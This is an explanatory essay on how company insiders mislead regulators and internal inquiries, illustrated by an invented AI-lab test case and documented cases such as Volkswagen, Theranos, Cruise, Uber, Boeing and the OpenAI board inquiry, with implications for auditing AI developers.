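# Why insiders mislead investigators and what that means for AI lab oversight

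## What does it mean to mislead an investigator?

To mislead an investigator is to make them believe something false about what happened, or keep them believing it, through false statements, selective truths or deliberate withholding. An investigator is someone whose job is to find out what happened. They may be a regulator, a court, a legislature, a law firm hired by the company, or an outside evaluator, meaning an independent organisation that a company lets in to assess its products or practices. Most of the people who know what happened are insiders, meaning current and former employees, executives and contractors who learned of the company's conduct by working there.

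Companies that build the most capable AI systems now face questions from all of these. Many publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company promises, for instance, to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of such companies at twelve as of May 2025. It points out that the people who carry out a framework know far more about whether the company keeps to it than anyone else does, including the company's own board and senior management.

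### Why documents and logs are not enough

In an invented case, a developer's framework requires every new model to pass a test of whether it would help a beginner make a biological weapon. On 3 March the model fails. Paul, who runs the release, walks over to Ines, the engineer responsible for the test, and tells her to remove the fifty hardest questions and run it again. She tells him the shorter test will prove nothing, but runs it anyway. On 5 March the model passes. A week later the developer releases the model and announces that it passed the required test.

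The company's logs, if they are complete, contain both runs and both lists of questions, but not the reason for the change. Perhaps Paul had discovered that the fifty questions were faulty, which would make the second run the better test, or perhaps he had a launch date to meet. He gave the instruction aloud and Ines gave her warning aloud, so there is no record of either. An investigator with the logs of several thousand test runs might never open these two unless somebody who was there suggested looking at the first week of March.

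Homewood and colleagues sort the material a reviewer can use into four tiers: structural (organisation charts, board minutes), procedural (process documents, internal reports), operational (staff interviews, walkthroughs of how a task gets done) and technical (system logs, access to the model itself). They say the operational tier brings out what staff know but never wrote down. They add that staff who know a reviewer will read their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record. If they do, the written record will contain less of what an investigator is looking for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also lists staff interviews among the things an auditor should have, alongside model internals, governance records and figures on computing use.

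Investigators also need the log to check what people tell them. Ines's story about the fifty questions is unverified until they confirm from the log that there were two runs and that the second was shorter.

### From honest error to destroyed evidence

Suppose an investigator now asks Ines about the test. She could leave the investigator misinformed or uninformed in several ways, and these would support quite different conclusions about her.

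Ines may be wrong. If a dashboard mislabelled the runs and she reports that the model passed at the first attempt, the investigator ends up with a false belief, but Ines has not lied. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether an honest mistake can count as deceiving someone, and many reserve the word "deceive" for intentional acts. That convention is useful for an inquiry because an honest error needs little more than a correction.

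Ines may also not know about the first run. If she was on leave on 3 March and says "I only know about the second run", the investigator learns nothing about the first, but she hasn't deceived anyone. The same statement would be a lie if she had been at her desk that day, and it would be hard to expose because "I don't know" and "I don't remember" are claims about her own mind.

Failing to volunteer information is the hard case. The investigator asks what happened on 5 March, and Ines describes that day accurately but doesn't mention the earlier runs. If the investigator has no view about those runs, Ines has kept a fact back and the investigator is merely uninformed. But if the investigator remarks that the model evidently passed first time, and Ines notices the mistake and deliberately lets it stand, she is sustaining a false belief. Some philosophers call that deception by omission. Others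 resist applying the word when a person is only left ignorant, because being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is, for example, doesn't have a false belief about it. So the same silence may or may not count as deception, depending on what the listener already believes and what the silent person knows about that belief.

An open refusal is much less misleading than a deceptive answer. An investigator who is told "I won't answer that" still lacks the information, but knows it is missing and can ask someone else or check the logs.

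A selective truth sounds more helpful but does more damage. "It passed on 5 March, comfortably" is accurate, but an investigator who hears it will conclude that the model met the framework. Philosophers call this a palter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that the former boyfriend has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also went out with him the night before. A palter is not a lie under the traditional definition, but when it works, it deceives just as thoroughly.

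If Ines tells an investigator "We ran the test once and it passed" and believes that is false, she is lying. She is still lying if the investigator has the log open and doesn't believe her, though in that case she has only tried to deceive, since deceiving someone requires success. A lie can even turn out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery where he is sure his comrade is not hiding, and they find the comrade there. Proving a statement false therefore doesn't prove that the witness lied. Investigators need evidence of what the witness believed at the time. An employee who changes an account, or whose account turns out to be wrong, may only have misremembered.

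Finally, Ines could delete the log of 3 March. This isn't a lie, because she makes no statement. If the remaining records look complete and the investigator concludes from them that there was only one run, Ines has deceived the investigator by arranging the evidence. If the deletion leaves an obvious gap, the investigator doesn't know what the log contained and becomes suspicious.

### Who is asking

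What Ines risks by each of these, and what the investigator can do about it, depends on who sits across the table.

| Investigator | Who appoints it | Can it compel answers? | Oath? | Confidentiality for the interviewee | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm in a company-commissioned inquiry | The company or its board | Not by law, but the company can dismiss those who refuse | No | None against the company | The company, which decides who else does |
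| Outside evaluator | The developer, by contract | No | No | Whatever the contract provides | The developer; often a shortened version for the public |
| US securities regulator, formal investigation | Statute | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | Limited: the inquiry is normally non-public, but the agency can use the testimony | The agency; the public if it brings a case |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | EU law | It can demand documents, information and model access from the company | No | Mainly for business secrets | The Commission and, after preliminary findings, the company |
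| Court or legislature | Law | Yes, by subpoena | Usually | Little | Usually the public |

In a company-commissioned inquiry, the company or its board hires a law firm, sets the scope and pays the bill. Outside evaluators have even less to work with, because they work on terms the developer has agreed to. Brundage and colleagues describe those terms as bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees, and note that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

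A regulator with subpoena power, by contrast, can compel people to give evidence. In a November 2019 letter, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019) told one recipient to produce documents and give sworn testimony. In an informal inquiry, though, SEC staff can ask for an interview but cannot require one, or require that it be under oath.

The European Commission has strong powers over AI models, but its powers over the people who make them are much less visible. It can request documents and information from a model's provider (European Commission, *Article 91*), evaluate the model itself, and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards (European Commission, *Article 92*). The detailed rules came in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. They allow access to source code, model weights (the numbers that make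 up a trained model) and hosting infrastructure, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. A provider that answers preliminary findings must do so in writing, through people authorised to act for it, and the information must be correct, complete and not misleading. The regulation has no provision on interviewing individual employees. In the invented case, the Commission could use the regulation to test the released model with all fifty questions put back, but it would put any question about why Paul removed them to the company.

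### The Upjohn warning

In the United States, a company-commissioned interview normally opens with a short speech that lawyers call the Upjohn warning. It is named after a drug maker whose case the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1981. Upjohn had learned from its accountants that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to win business. Its lawyers sent a questionnaire to managers abroad and interviewed 86 people. When the tax authority demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, Upjohn refused and claimed attorney-client privilege. This rule protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer from compelled disclosure if they were made to obtain legal advice.

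The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's ruling that the privilege covered only the senior people who would act on the advice. It reasoned that lawyers need the facts to advise a company, and that middle- and lower-level employees often have those facts. (Ines, not the chief executive, knows about the fifty questions.) The privilege covers only what the employee told the lawyer, not the underlying facts, so the government could still question the same employees. It had already interviewed about 25 of them. People still misunderstand this distinction. In a 2025 case, a former deputy sheriff in Colorado relied on it to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, treats her attempt as a mistake.

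In Upjohn, the lower court had worried that a wide privilege would create a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The Supreme Court answered that outsiders end up no worse off than if the company's lawyers had never questioned employees. That seems right, but the outsider still has to find the same people and question them again later, without being able to compare their answers with the first ones. The government also complained that the company had forbidden employees to answer questions the company considered irrelevant.

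The warnings, which the opinion doesn't mention, arose later from the question of who holds the privilege when an employee talks to the company's lawyer. *Upjohn Warnings* (2009), a report by a working group of the American Bar Association (ABA), provides model text that addresses this in its first lines: "I represent only Corporation A, and I do not represent you personally." Under the model text, the privilege belongs only to the company, which may waive it and disclose the conversation to federal or state agencies "at its sole discretion, and without notifying you". The employee must keep the conversation confidential, except from their own lawyer, but may discuss the facts of what happened, and the ABA notes that this leaves room to report wrongdoing to law enforcement. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) offers a sample warning in nearly the same words.

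The warning informs the employee, but it mainly protects the company. The ABA report traces its importance to federal guidelines that gave companies under investigation credit for cooperating, which gave them a reason to hand over what their employees had said. An employee who hadn't been warned might claim to be a client too and try to block the handover. Some have tried, but courts have given them little help. Morvillo Abramowitz (2021) reviewed the cases and observed that an employee who received no warning often has no adequate remedy.

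Staying silent is also risky. According to the ABA, employees who refuse to cooperate with an internal investigation face discipline under most corporate policies, which can include dismissal. UB Greensfelder reports that some lawyers mention this in the warning itself. Dismissal can be expensive at an AI developer, because staff commonly receive part of their pay as equity (shares or options to buy shares). Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over months or years, and someone who leaves early loses whatever hasn't vested. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell until the company arranges a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees can sell some of their shares. Homewood and colleagues list the wish to keep high pay among the reasons employees may withhold information from reviewers.

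Lawyers on both sides of these interviews think the warning itself affects candour. Neuberger, Pamperin and Vernaglia (2024), writing for lawyers who conduct the interviews, say that hearing it can cost the interviewer some of the employee's trust. The ABA report cautions that asking employees to sign a written version can have a chilling effect. *Avoiding the Pitfalls of Internal Corporate Investigations* (2023), by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a firm that represents whistleblowers, stresses that the company may give employees' incriminating statements to the government, which is the danger behind that reaction. These are professional judgements, and none of these lawyers measured how much less people say.

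Ines has good reason to answer each question truthfully but briefly. The law firm Willkie explains that interviews usually come after the document review, so she should assume that the lawyer has seen both test runs. A lie would therefore be foolish, and the ABA warns that government agencies might also treat a false statement to company counsel as a crime. If she refused to answer, she might lose her job and her unvested shares. A full account would include Paul coming to her desk and her own remark that the test would prove nothing, which would give the company a statement that she knew better and went along. She can instead say that she ran the test on 5 March, that the model passed, that the list of questions is in the log, and that Paul can explain how he chose them. All of this is true, but whether it leaves the lawyer uninformed or deceived depends on whether the lawyer, contrary to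 her assumption, has missed the run on 3 March, and on whether Ines notices that.

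## How have employees misled investigators in documented cases?

Ines is invented, but real employees have done nearly everything she could do, from giving a short, true answer to deleting a log. Some records of what they did are stronger evidence than others. A company that signs a plea agreement admits the facts in it, which is stronger evidence than one witness's trial testimony and much stronger than the opinion of a law firm the company was paying. But the agreement is strong evidence only against the company, because the employees the company blames usually haven't signed anything.

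### Volkswagen

In March 2014 some Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had measured the exhaust of three diesel cars while driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens among them emitted nitrogen oxides at up to about 40 times the US limit. Such cars passed the official test, which takes place on rollers in a laboratory. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which approves new cars for sale in the state, asked Volkswagen to explain the difference.

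Volkswagen's engine software recognised the official test, ran the emissions controls at full effect while it lasted, and cut them back on the road. US law calls such software a defeat device and bars the sale of cars that have one. Many people at the company knew about it. The fullest account of how staff hid it from regulators is the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department. The company accepted the statement as true. The statement identifies the managers only by letter.

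Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in the autumn of 2006. Supervisor B, who was in charge of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, decided to go ahead and told those at the meeting, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road. They explained this to Supervisors A and E, using a document that showed how the software worked. Each supervisor told them to destroy the document. The engineers then refined the software so that it also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, because nobody steers a car during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars it had already sold, and employees told regulators that the update was meant to improve the vehicles.

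When CARB asked its question, the supervisors chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April 2014 a task force briefed Supervisor E on the fines the company could face if regulators found the software. On 1 October employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues in a presentation to CARB. Volkswagen kept offering software and hardware fixes well into 2015, although its supervisors already knew the cause of the problem. The offers probably delayed CARB, which had to consider them.

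CARB asked increasingly specific questions and ran further tests of its own. In January 2015 it also refused to approve Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels until Audi, the subsidiary that had developed them, confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi employees gave CARB that assurance on 24 March, although these cars had a defeat device too. CARB approved them the next day.

By that summer the regulators were threatening not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, which would have stopped their sale in the United States. On 18 August, Supervisors A and D and others approved a script that would keep the software secret at a meeting with CARB the next day. One Volkswagen employee ignored the script at the meeting and explained that some of the 2.0-litre cars treated their exhaust differently on the test rollers than on the road. The statement of facts does not name the employee or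 give a motive.

The disclosure ended only one of the deceptions. On 3 September Supervisor D formally admitted to the defeat device in the 2.0-litre cars, but gave the false impression that he hadn't known about it before. On 2 November the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company over the 3.0-litre engines as well, and Volkswagen publicly denied it. Audi admitted it on 19 November, three months after the employee had spoken up about the smaller engine. It is also hard to say how much the employee's honesty changed, because CARB already had measurements that Volkswagen's explanations had failed to account for, and it was using its power to withhold approval. CARB might eventually have reached the truth without the disclosure.

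In the two weeks between the disclosure and the formal admission, Volkswagen's lawyers prepared a litigation hold, an order to staff to preserve documents for a coming legal case. An in-house lawyer told engineers that the hold was imminent and that they should check their documents. Several understood this as advice to delete documents before the hold took effect. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of files, and at least two asked people at an outside engineering company to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. In the statement of facts, the company agreed that these employees had acted to protect both Volkswagen and themselves, so it is unclear how much they acted from loyalty and how much from fear.

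The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) announced a $2.8 billion criminal fine, a $1.5 billion civil settlement and charges against six executives and employees. At sentencing, the department noted that one of the company's three felony convictions was for obstructing justice by destroying documents. Oliver Schmidt, a senior manager, pleaded guilty and, according to the department, admitted that he had answered questions from the California Air Resources Board at two meetings in August 2015 without revealing what he knew to be the real cause of the cars' emissions discrepancies. A judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

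### Theranos

CARB questioned people and got false answers. Laboratory inspectors spend more of their time walking around, looking at instruments and reading records, so an insider can mislead them by controlling what they see.

Theranos, a blood-testing start-up run by Elizabeth Holmes, was known for its own analyser, the Edison, but also used machines from other manufacturers. It kept the Edisons in a part of the laboratory that staff called Normandy. According to MassDevice, former laboratory director Adam Rosendorff testified at Holmes's trial in 2021 that employees had instructions not to enter Normandy during an inspection by the California Department of Public Health. He also described a New York inspection at which paper covered the bulletin boards so that the inspectors couldn't see what was on them.

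Part of this had been public for years. The Verge (2015) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* account that staff in Normandy were told not to enter or leave during a federal inspection, while the inspectors toured the section with machines bought from other companies and never saw an Edison. The Verge also obtained the inspection documents, which were consistent with that account. State officials often inspect laboratories for the federal regulator, so the *Journal* and Rosendorff may have been describing the same visit.

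This method doesn't require anyone to make a false statement. An inspector who is shown a working laboratory, and sees nobody come through another door, may well assume that the tour covered everything. If so, whoever gave the instruction has deceived the inspector by arranging what the inspector saw. A technician who stayed at a bench for an afternoon on a manager's instruction is much harder to judge, since the technician may not have known what the inspectors had been told about the rest of the building. Rosendorff's testimony, as reported, doesn't establish what the inspectors believed or whether they asked to see everything.

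Former employees reported Theranos to the authorities. Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratory, complained to the federal regulator, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), in 2015. According to Dark Daily, she said at the later trial of Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's former president, that Theranos had gone to extreme lengths to cover up what was happening in the laboratory, and that she had known there could be consequences for reporting it. CMS inspected again in November 2015, and in January 2016 it wrote to the company that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety" (Fortune, 2016).

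By then Theranos had a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, who joined in late 2015 and spent his first months responding to the regulator's findings. According to The Almanac (2021), Das told the jury that he concluded the Edisons had never worked, and that he voided two years of patient tests run on them. He had no past statements about the machines to defend, which must have made it easier to reach that conclusion and state it.

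Prosecutors charged Holmes with defrauding investors, doctors and patients. In January 2022 the jury convicted her on four investor counts and acquitted her on the patient counts it decided. A second jury convicted Balwani on every count. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reports that the Supreme Court has declined to hear his appeal against the conviction and a sentence of nearly 13 years. Neither jury had to decide whether anyone had misled the inspectors. No court has made a finding about the closed door at Normandy, so the account of it rests on sworn testimony and press reports.

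### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a self-driving AI developer owned by General Motors (GM). According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet and caused severe injuries.

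City, state and federal officials wanted to know what Cruise's car had done. The Verge reported that Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its dealings with regulators, found that before a meeting with the San Francisco mayor's office on 3 October, over 100 employees knew the car had dragged a pedestrian. Some of those who had to explain the accident didn't know. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that colleagues who knew hadn't told them, and that the people giving the briefing found out "on the fly" as they watched the video.

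That 45-second video, which showed the car's second movement, was most of what Cruise offered officials that day. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise played or tried to play the video at its briefings on 3 October, but that internet trouble at three meetings had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly and in full. Nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had dragged the woman. According to documents that Fortune cites, Cruise said in some early communications only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

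California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) complained that the video it saw left out the dragging, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to the programmer Dan Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, the DMV claimed that Cruise had failed to disclose the car's second movement. Cruise answered that it had shown the whole video. Both could be right if the picture froze during the call. In that case, the Cruise employees on the call misled the DMV only if they noticed that officials had missed the dragging and chose not to tell them. That would be hard to prove even with a recording, because it depends on what a few people saw on a screen and thought about it.

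The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, uncoordinated processes and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. In its statement on the findings, Cruise stressed the conclusion that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to deceive regulators in the oral briefings. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor who works on automated driving, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. He observed that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing on GM's and almost nothing on communications between the two companies.

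In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving a false written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but suspend it while the company keeps certain promises. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the agreement runs for three years and that the details Cruise had failed to disclose included its vehicle dragging a pedestrian.

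The law firm's January conclusion and Cruise's November admission are compatible, even though the headlines first suggested that nobody at Cruise had meant to deceive anyone and later that the company had. The law firm's conclusion covered what people said in meetings and went only as far as the evidence it then had, while the company's admission covered a document. Still, a company-commissioned inquiry with 88 interviews hadn't established what mattered most to a prosecutor, which is a good reason to read its phrase "does not establish" literally and not as an acquittal.

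In December 2023, California's utilities commission, which also licensed Cruise's cars, ordered the company to explain why it had left the dragging out of its original account and supplied no footage, according to InsideEVs. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and a co-founder, Daniel Kan, had resigned in November. Soon afterwards Cruise announced that it would lay off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

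### Uber

At Cruise, the people who knew what had happened were often not the ones who briefed officials, but at Uber, Joseph Sullivan did both. He became chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating how the company protected personal data. A hacker had broken into Uber's files in 2014 and taken information on tens of thousands of drivers. Sullivan gave the FTC's staff a presentation, testified about encryption and other subjects, and supervised at least two of Uber's official statements to the agency.

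Judge Margaret McKeown's 2025 appeal court opinion in the criminal case that followed, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, recounts what happened next. In October 2016 hackers got in by much the same route and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Nobody at Uber told the FTC, although it was investigating this type of breach. Sullivan and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme and didn't mention that they had downloaded anything. (Companies use such programmes to reward outsiders who report security flaws.) Uber paid the hackers $100,000.

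Sullivan then controlled what others knew. He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He falsely told other employees that he had informed the company's general counsel. He left old statements to the FTC about encryption uncorrected and approved new ones, even though he and his team understood that news of the breach would "play very badly based on previous assertions". The FTC did not know about the breach, and it also held a false belief that Sullivan had helped create and was helping to maintain.

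The secret lasted about a year and came out after Uber changed its chief executive. In the autumn of 2017, Sullivan told the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded no data. He also left out the size of the breach and of the payment. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach publicly. The FTC, which had by then accepted a settlement with Uber, withdrew its acceptance, rewrote its complaint and imposed further reporting duties.

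In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony, in this case the hackers'. He received three years' probation. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026), which argues the government's side, quotes the sentencing judge as saying Sullivan had been "very successful" at keeping the breach secret. The judge spoke of "misguided loyalty to an employer" and of gambling on concealment, but did not say which had motivated Sullivan. He warned that a similar defendant tomorrow would go to prison even with "the character of Pope Francis".

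On appeal, Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC about the breach, and that the trial judge should have told the jury it couldn't convict him for withholding information unless he had one. The appeal court did not decide whether he was right. It reasoned that Uber had a duty to disclose, and that any jury that found Sullivan had withheld the breach to influence the investigation would also have had to find that he wilfully caused Uber to break that duty. An employee can therefore commit obstruction by keeping a company from disclosing what it must. That court has not settled whether an employee with no duty to speak commits obstruction merely by keeping quiet.

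Sullivan also argued that he had told Kalanick and that he had believed the agreement made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. The court rejected both arguments, noting that an agreement really meant to make the access lawful would have described what the hackers did. It upheld the conviction in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion in November. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, as its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows.

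### The Boeing pilot

The case against Mark Forkner looked at first like one of the easiest to prove. He was the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX, a new version of an old airliner. Boeing wanted pilots to need little training to fly it, and Forkner dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided how much they would need. The plane had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Forkner told the FAA that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight, and proposed leaving it out of the pilots' manual.

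That had once been true, but Boeing's engineers had since extended MCAS to much lower speeds. In November 2016 Forkner saw the software act at low speed while flying a simulator. He messaged a colleague that it was "running rampant in the sim" and added, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Forkner did not correct what he had told the FAA, and a few months later he again asked for MCAS to be left out of the training material. The FAA's 2017 report on pilot training didn't mention MCAS. In 2018 and 2019 two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died.

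Boeing admitted in a January 2021 deferred prosecution agreement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group. That October, prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him on all four remaining counts after deliberating for less than two hours.

In the message that seemed to convict him, Forkner used the word "unknowingly", and an honest mistake isn't a lie. The prosecution therefore depended on what he understood afterwards. If he realised in November that the real aircraft now behaved this way, and deliberately let the FAA go on believing otherwise, he deceived it. If he thought the simulator was faulty, as the defence maintained, he had nothing to correct. His lawyers also argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. The jury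 acquitted him without giving reasons. Its verdict means that prosecutors failed to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, which doesn't establish that he was honest.

Boeing's admission and Forkner's acquittal seem to conflict, but they were reached in different ways. A company that settles has an interest in ending the matter, and it can agree to an account of what its employees did without giving them a say. A prosecutor has to prove that account against a defendant who contests it. This difference also matters in the other cases. Volkswagen's statement of facts, for example, is supported by dates, meetings and emails and is good evidence of what the company did, but it doesn't establish that Supervisor D is guilty of a crime.

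A company can also mislead a regulator without anyone doing so deliberately, if the employees who speak to the regulator are sincere but don't know what their colleagues know. At Boeing, some engineers knew how MCAS had changed, while a pilot talked to the FAA group about training. At Cruise, over 100 people knew about the dragging, but some of those who met officials did not. Sullivan was easier to convict because he knew about the breach, had testified to the FTC himself and approved the later statements.

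### Only failed concealments become cases

No investigator in these cases got the whole truth the first time they asked. CARB had measurements from a university. CMS had a complaint from a former employee, and later a new laboratory director who had no stake in the old results. The FTC learned of the second breach because Uber had replaced its chief executive. The first answers were mostly incomplete, and outright falsehoods tended to come later, after someone asked a question that an incomplete answer wouldn't satisfy. Audi, for example, issued its flat denial after CARB had asked directly about the larger engine.

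These cases can't establish that deceptions of this kind usually end when an insider comes forward or an outsider takes a measurement. Someone who successfully hides a fact from an investigator leaves no plea agreement, trial or report, so a concealment that no insider reveals and no outsider can measure would be missing from a collection like this one. We may learn from these cases how concealments fail, but very little about how most of them turn out.

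These cases can't show how common concealment is, because a case is only documented once the concealment has failed. Four known cases would imply about eight serious concealments in total if investigators eventually discover half of them, but about two hundred if they discover one in fifty. Nothing in the Volkswagen or Uber files helps to choose between these figures.

Honest answers are also missing from the record. When an engineer tells a regulator that a test failed, the product gets corrected and perhaps a note goes into an archive, but nobody writes a book about it. Anyone who has read only about Volkswagen and Theranos will probably overestimate how often employees lie when questioned. The known cases therefore leave out both successful liars and truthful witnesses, and nobody knows how large either group is. Prosecutors narrow the record further because they tend to bring cases they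 think they can prove, which favours written lies over spoken ones and deleted files over things nobody ever wrote down.

Concealment is more likely to last where outsiders can't run their own tests. Anyone could check a Volkswagen's emissions by renting the car, putting a sensor on its exhaust and driving it around California. Nobody outside an AI developer can do the same with a model it hasn't released, or with an internal test it ran once and then reran with fewer questions. Investigators there have fewer ways to discover false answers, so the same share of false answers would produce fewer known cases.

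The best evidence that some concealments succeed is how well the ones we know about worked before they were discovered. Volkswagen sold cars with defeat devices for about seven years. Uber reached a settlement with the FTC while hiding a breach larger than the one under investigation, and the FTC might never have found out if Kalanick had kept his job. Audi's answer about its 3.0-litre engine worked from 25 March to 2 November 2015. CARB had suspected the right engine and asked the right question, but it approved the cars because Audi's employees told it there was nothing to find.

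## What did the inquiry into OpenAI's chief executive learn from staff?

In the best-known inquiry inside an AI developer, the law firm WilmerHale questioned dozens of people in the winter of 2023–24 about why the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Outsiders could read a different law firm's report on Cruise and point out what it left out, but OpenAI published only a short summary of WilmerHale's inquiry, which quotes no witnesses. Sworn testimony in a later lawsuit has filled some of the gaps.

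### The dismissal and the letter

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2023) describes what followed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and moved to rehire Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a member of the board that dismissed Altman, soon said he regretted his role. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, over 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. They wanted Altman and Brockman back, and on 21 November the board agreed.

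The letter shows what employees wanted, but very little about what they knew. The directors had given hardly any explanation, so most of the people who signed couldn't have judged whether Altman had been candid with the board. Some may have signed because they admired him, and others because they feared for the company or a pending tender offer. They also weren't answering an investigator's questions, so signing the letter isn't evidence that anyone misled an investigator.

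### How the inquiry worked

Altman was back in charge before the inquiry began. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, he and Bret Taylor told staff in late November who would now run the company. Taylor chaired the new board, whose other members were Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only director left from the old one. Altman wrote that the three would oversee an independent review of recent events, among other tasks, and that he looked forward to working closely with them on these tasks. The remark was probably a courtesy, but Altman was the main subject of the review.

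The board then gave the job to a committee of Taylor and Summers, leaving out D'Angelo, who had helped to dismiss Altman. The committee interviewed several law firms and on 8 December hired WilmerHale to review the events around the dismissal. According to OpenAI, the lawyers also examined management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board or that the lawyers found themselves. They interviewed former directors, executives, advisers and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

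OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal. It concluded that the board had given its real reasons in its public statement, and that these did not include concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. WilmerHale considered the board free to dismiss him, but found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat.

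Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that the inquiry had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his dismissal. The title omits the qualification about dismissal, which matters because a chief executive can mislead directors without obliging them to dismiss him. The inquiry's summary confirms that the former directors believed Altman hadn't been candid, but it doesn't state whether they were right. Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the summary also didn't explain what caused the loss of trust.

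It is also unclear what the lawyers promised the people they interviewed. A commenter on an internet forum wrote at the time, from hearsay, that they were not offering confidentiality. This is unconfirmed, though such terms would be normal in an inquiry commissioned by a company. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors when it announced the result, too late to help this inquiry. The lawyers reported to Taylor and Summers, not to Altman, but their client was still the company Altman ran, and employees interviewed in January 2024 who had something damaging to say about him had to say it to those lawyers.

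### No written report

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker*, for which they spoke to more than a hundred people. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) says that it drew on memos by OpenAI staff, which the reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that they had found no smoking gun, only many small incidents that added up for people like Sutskever.

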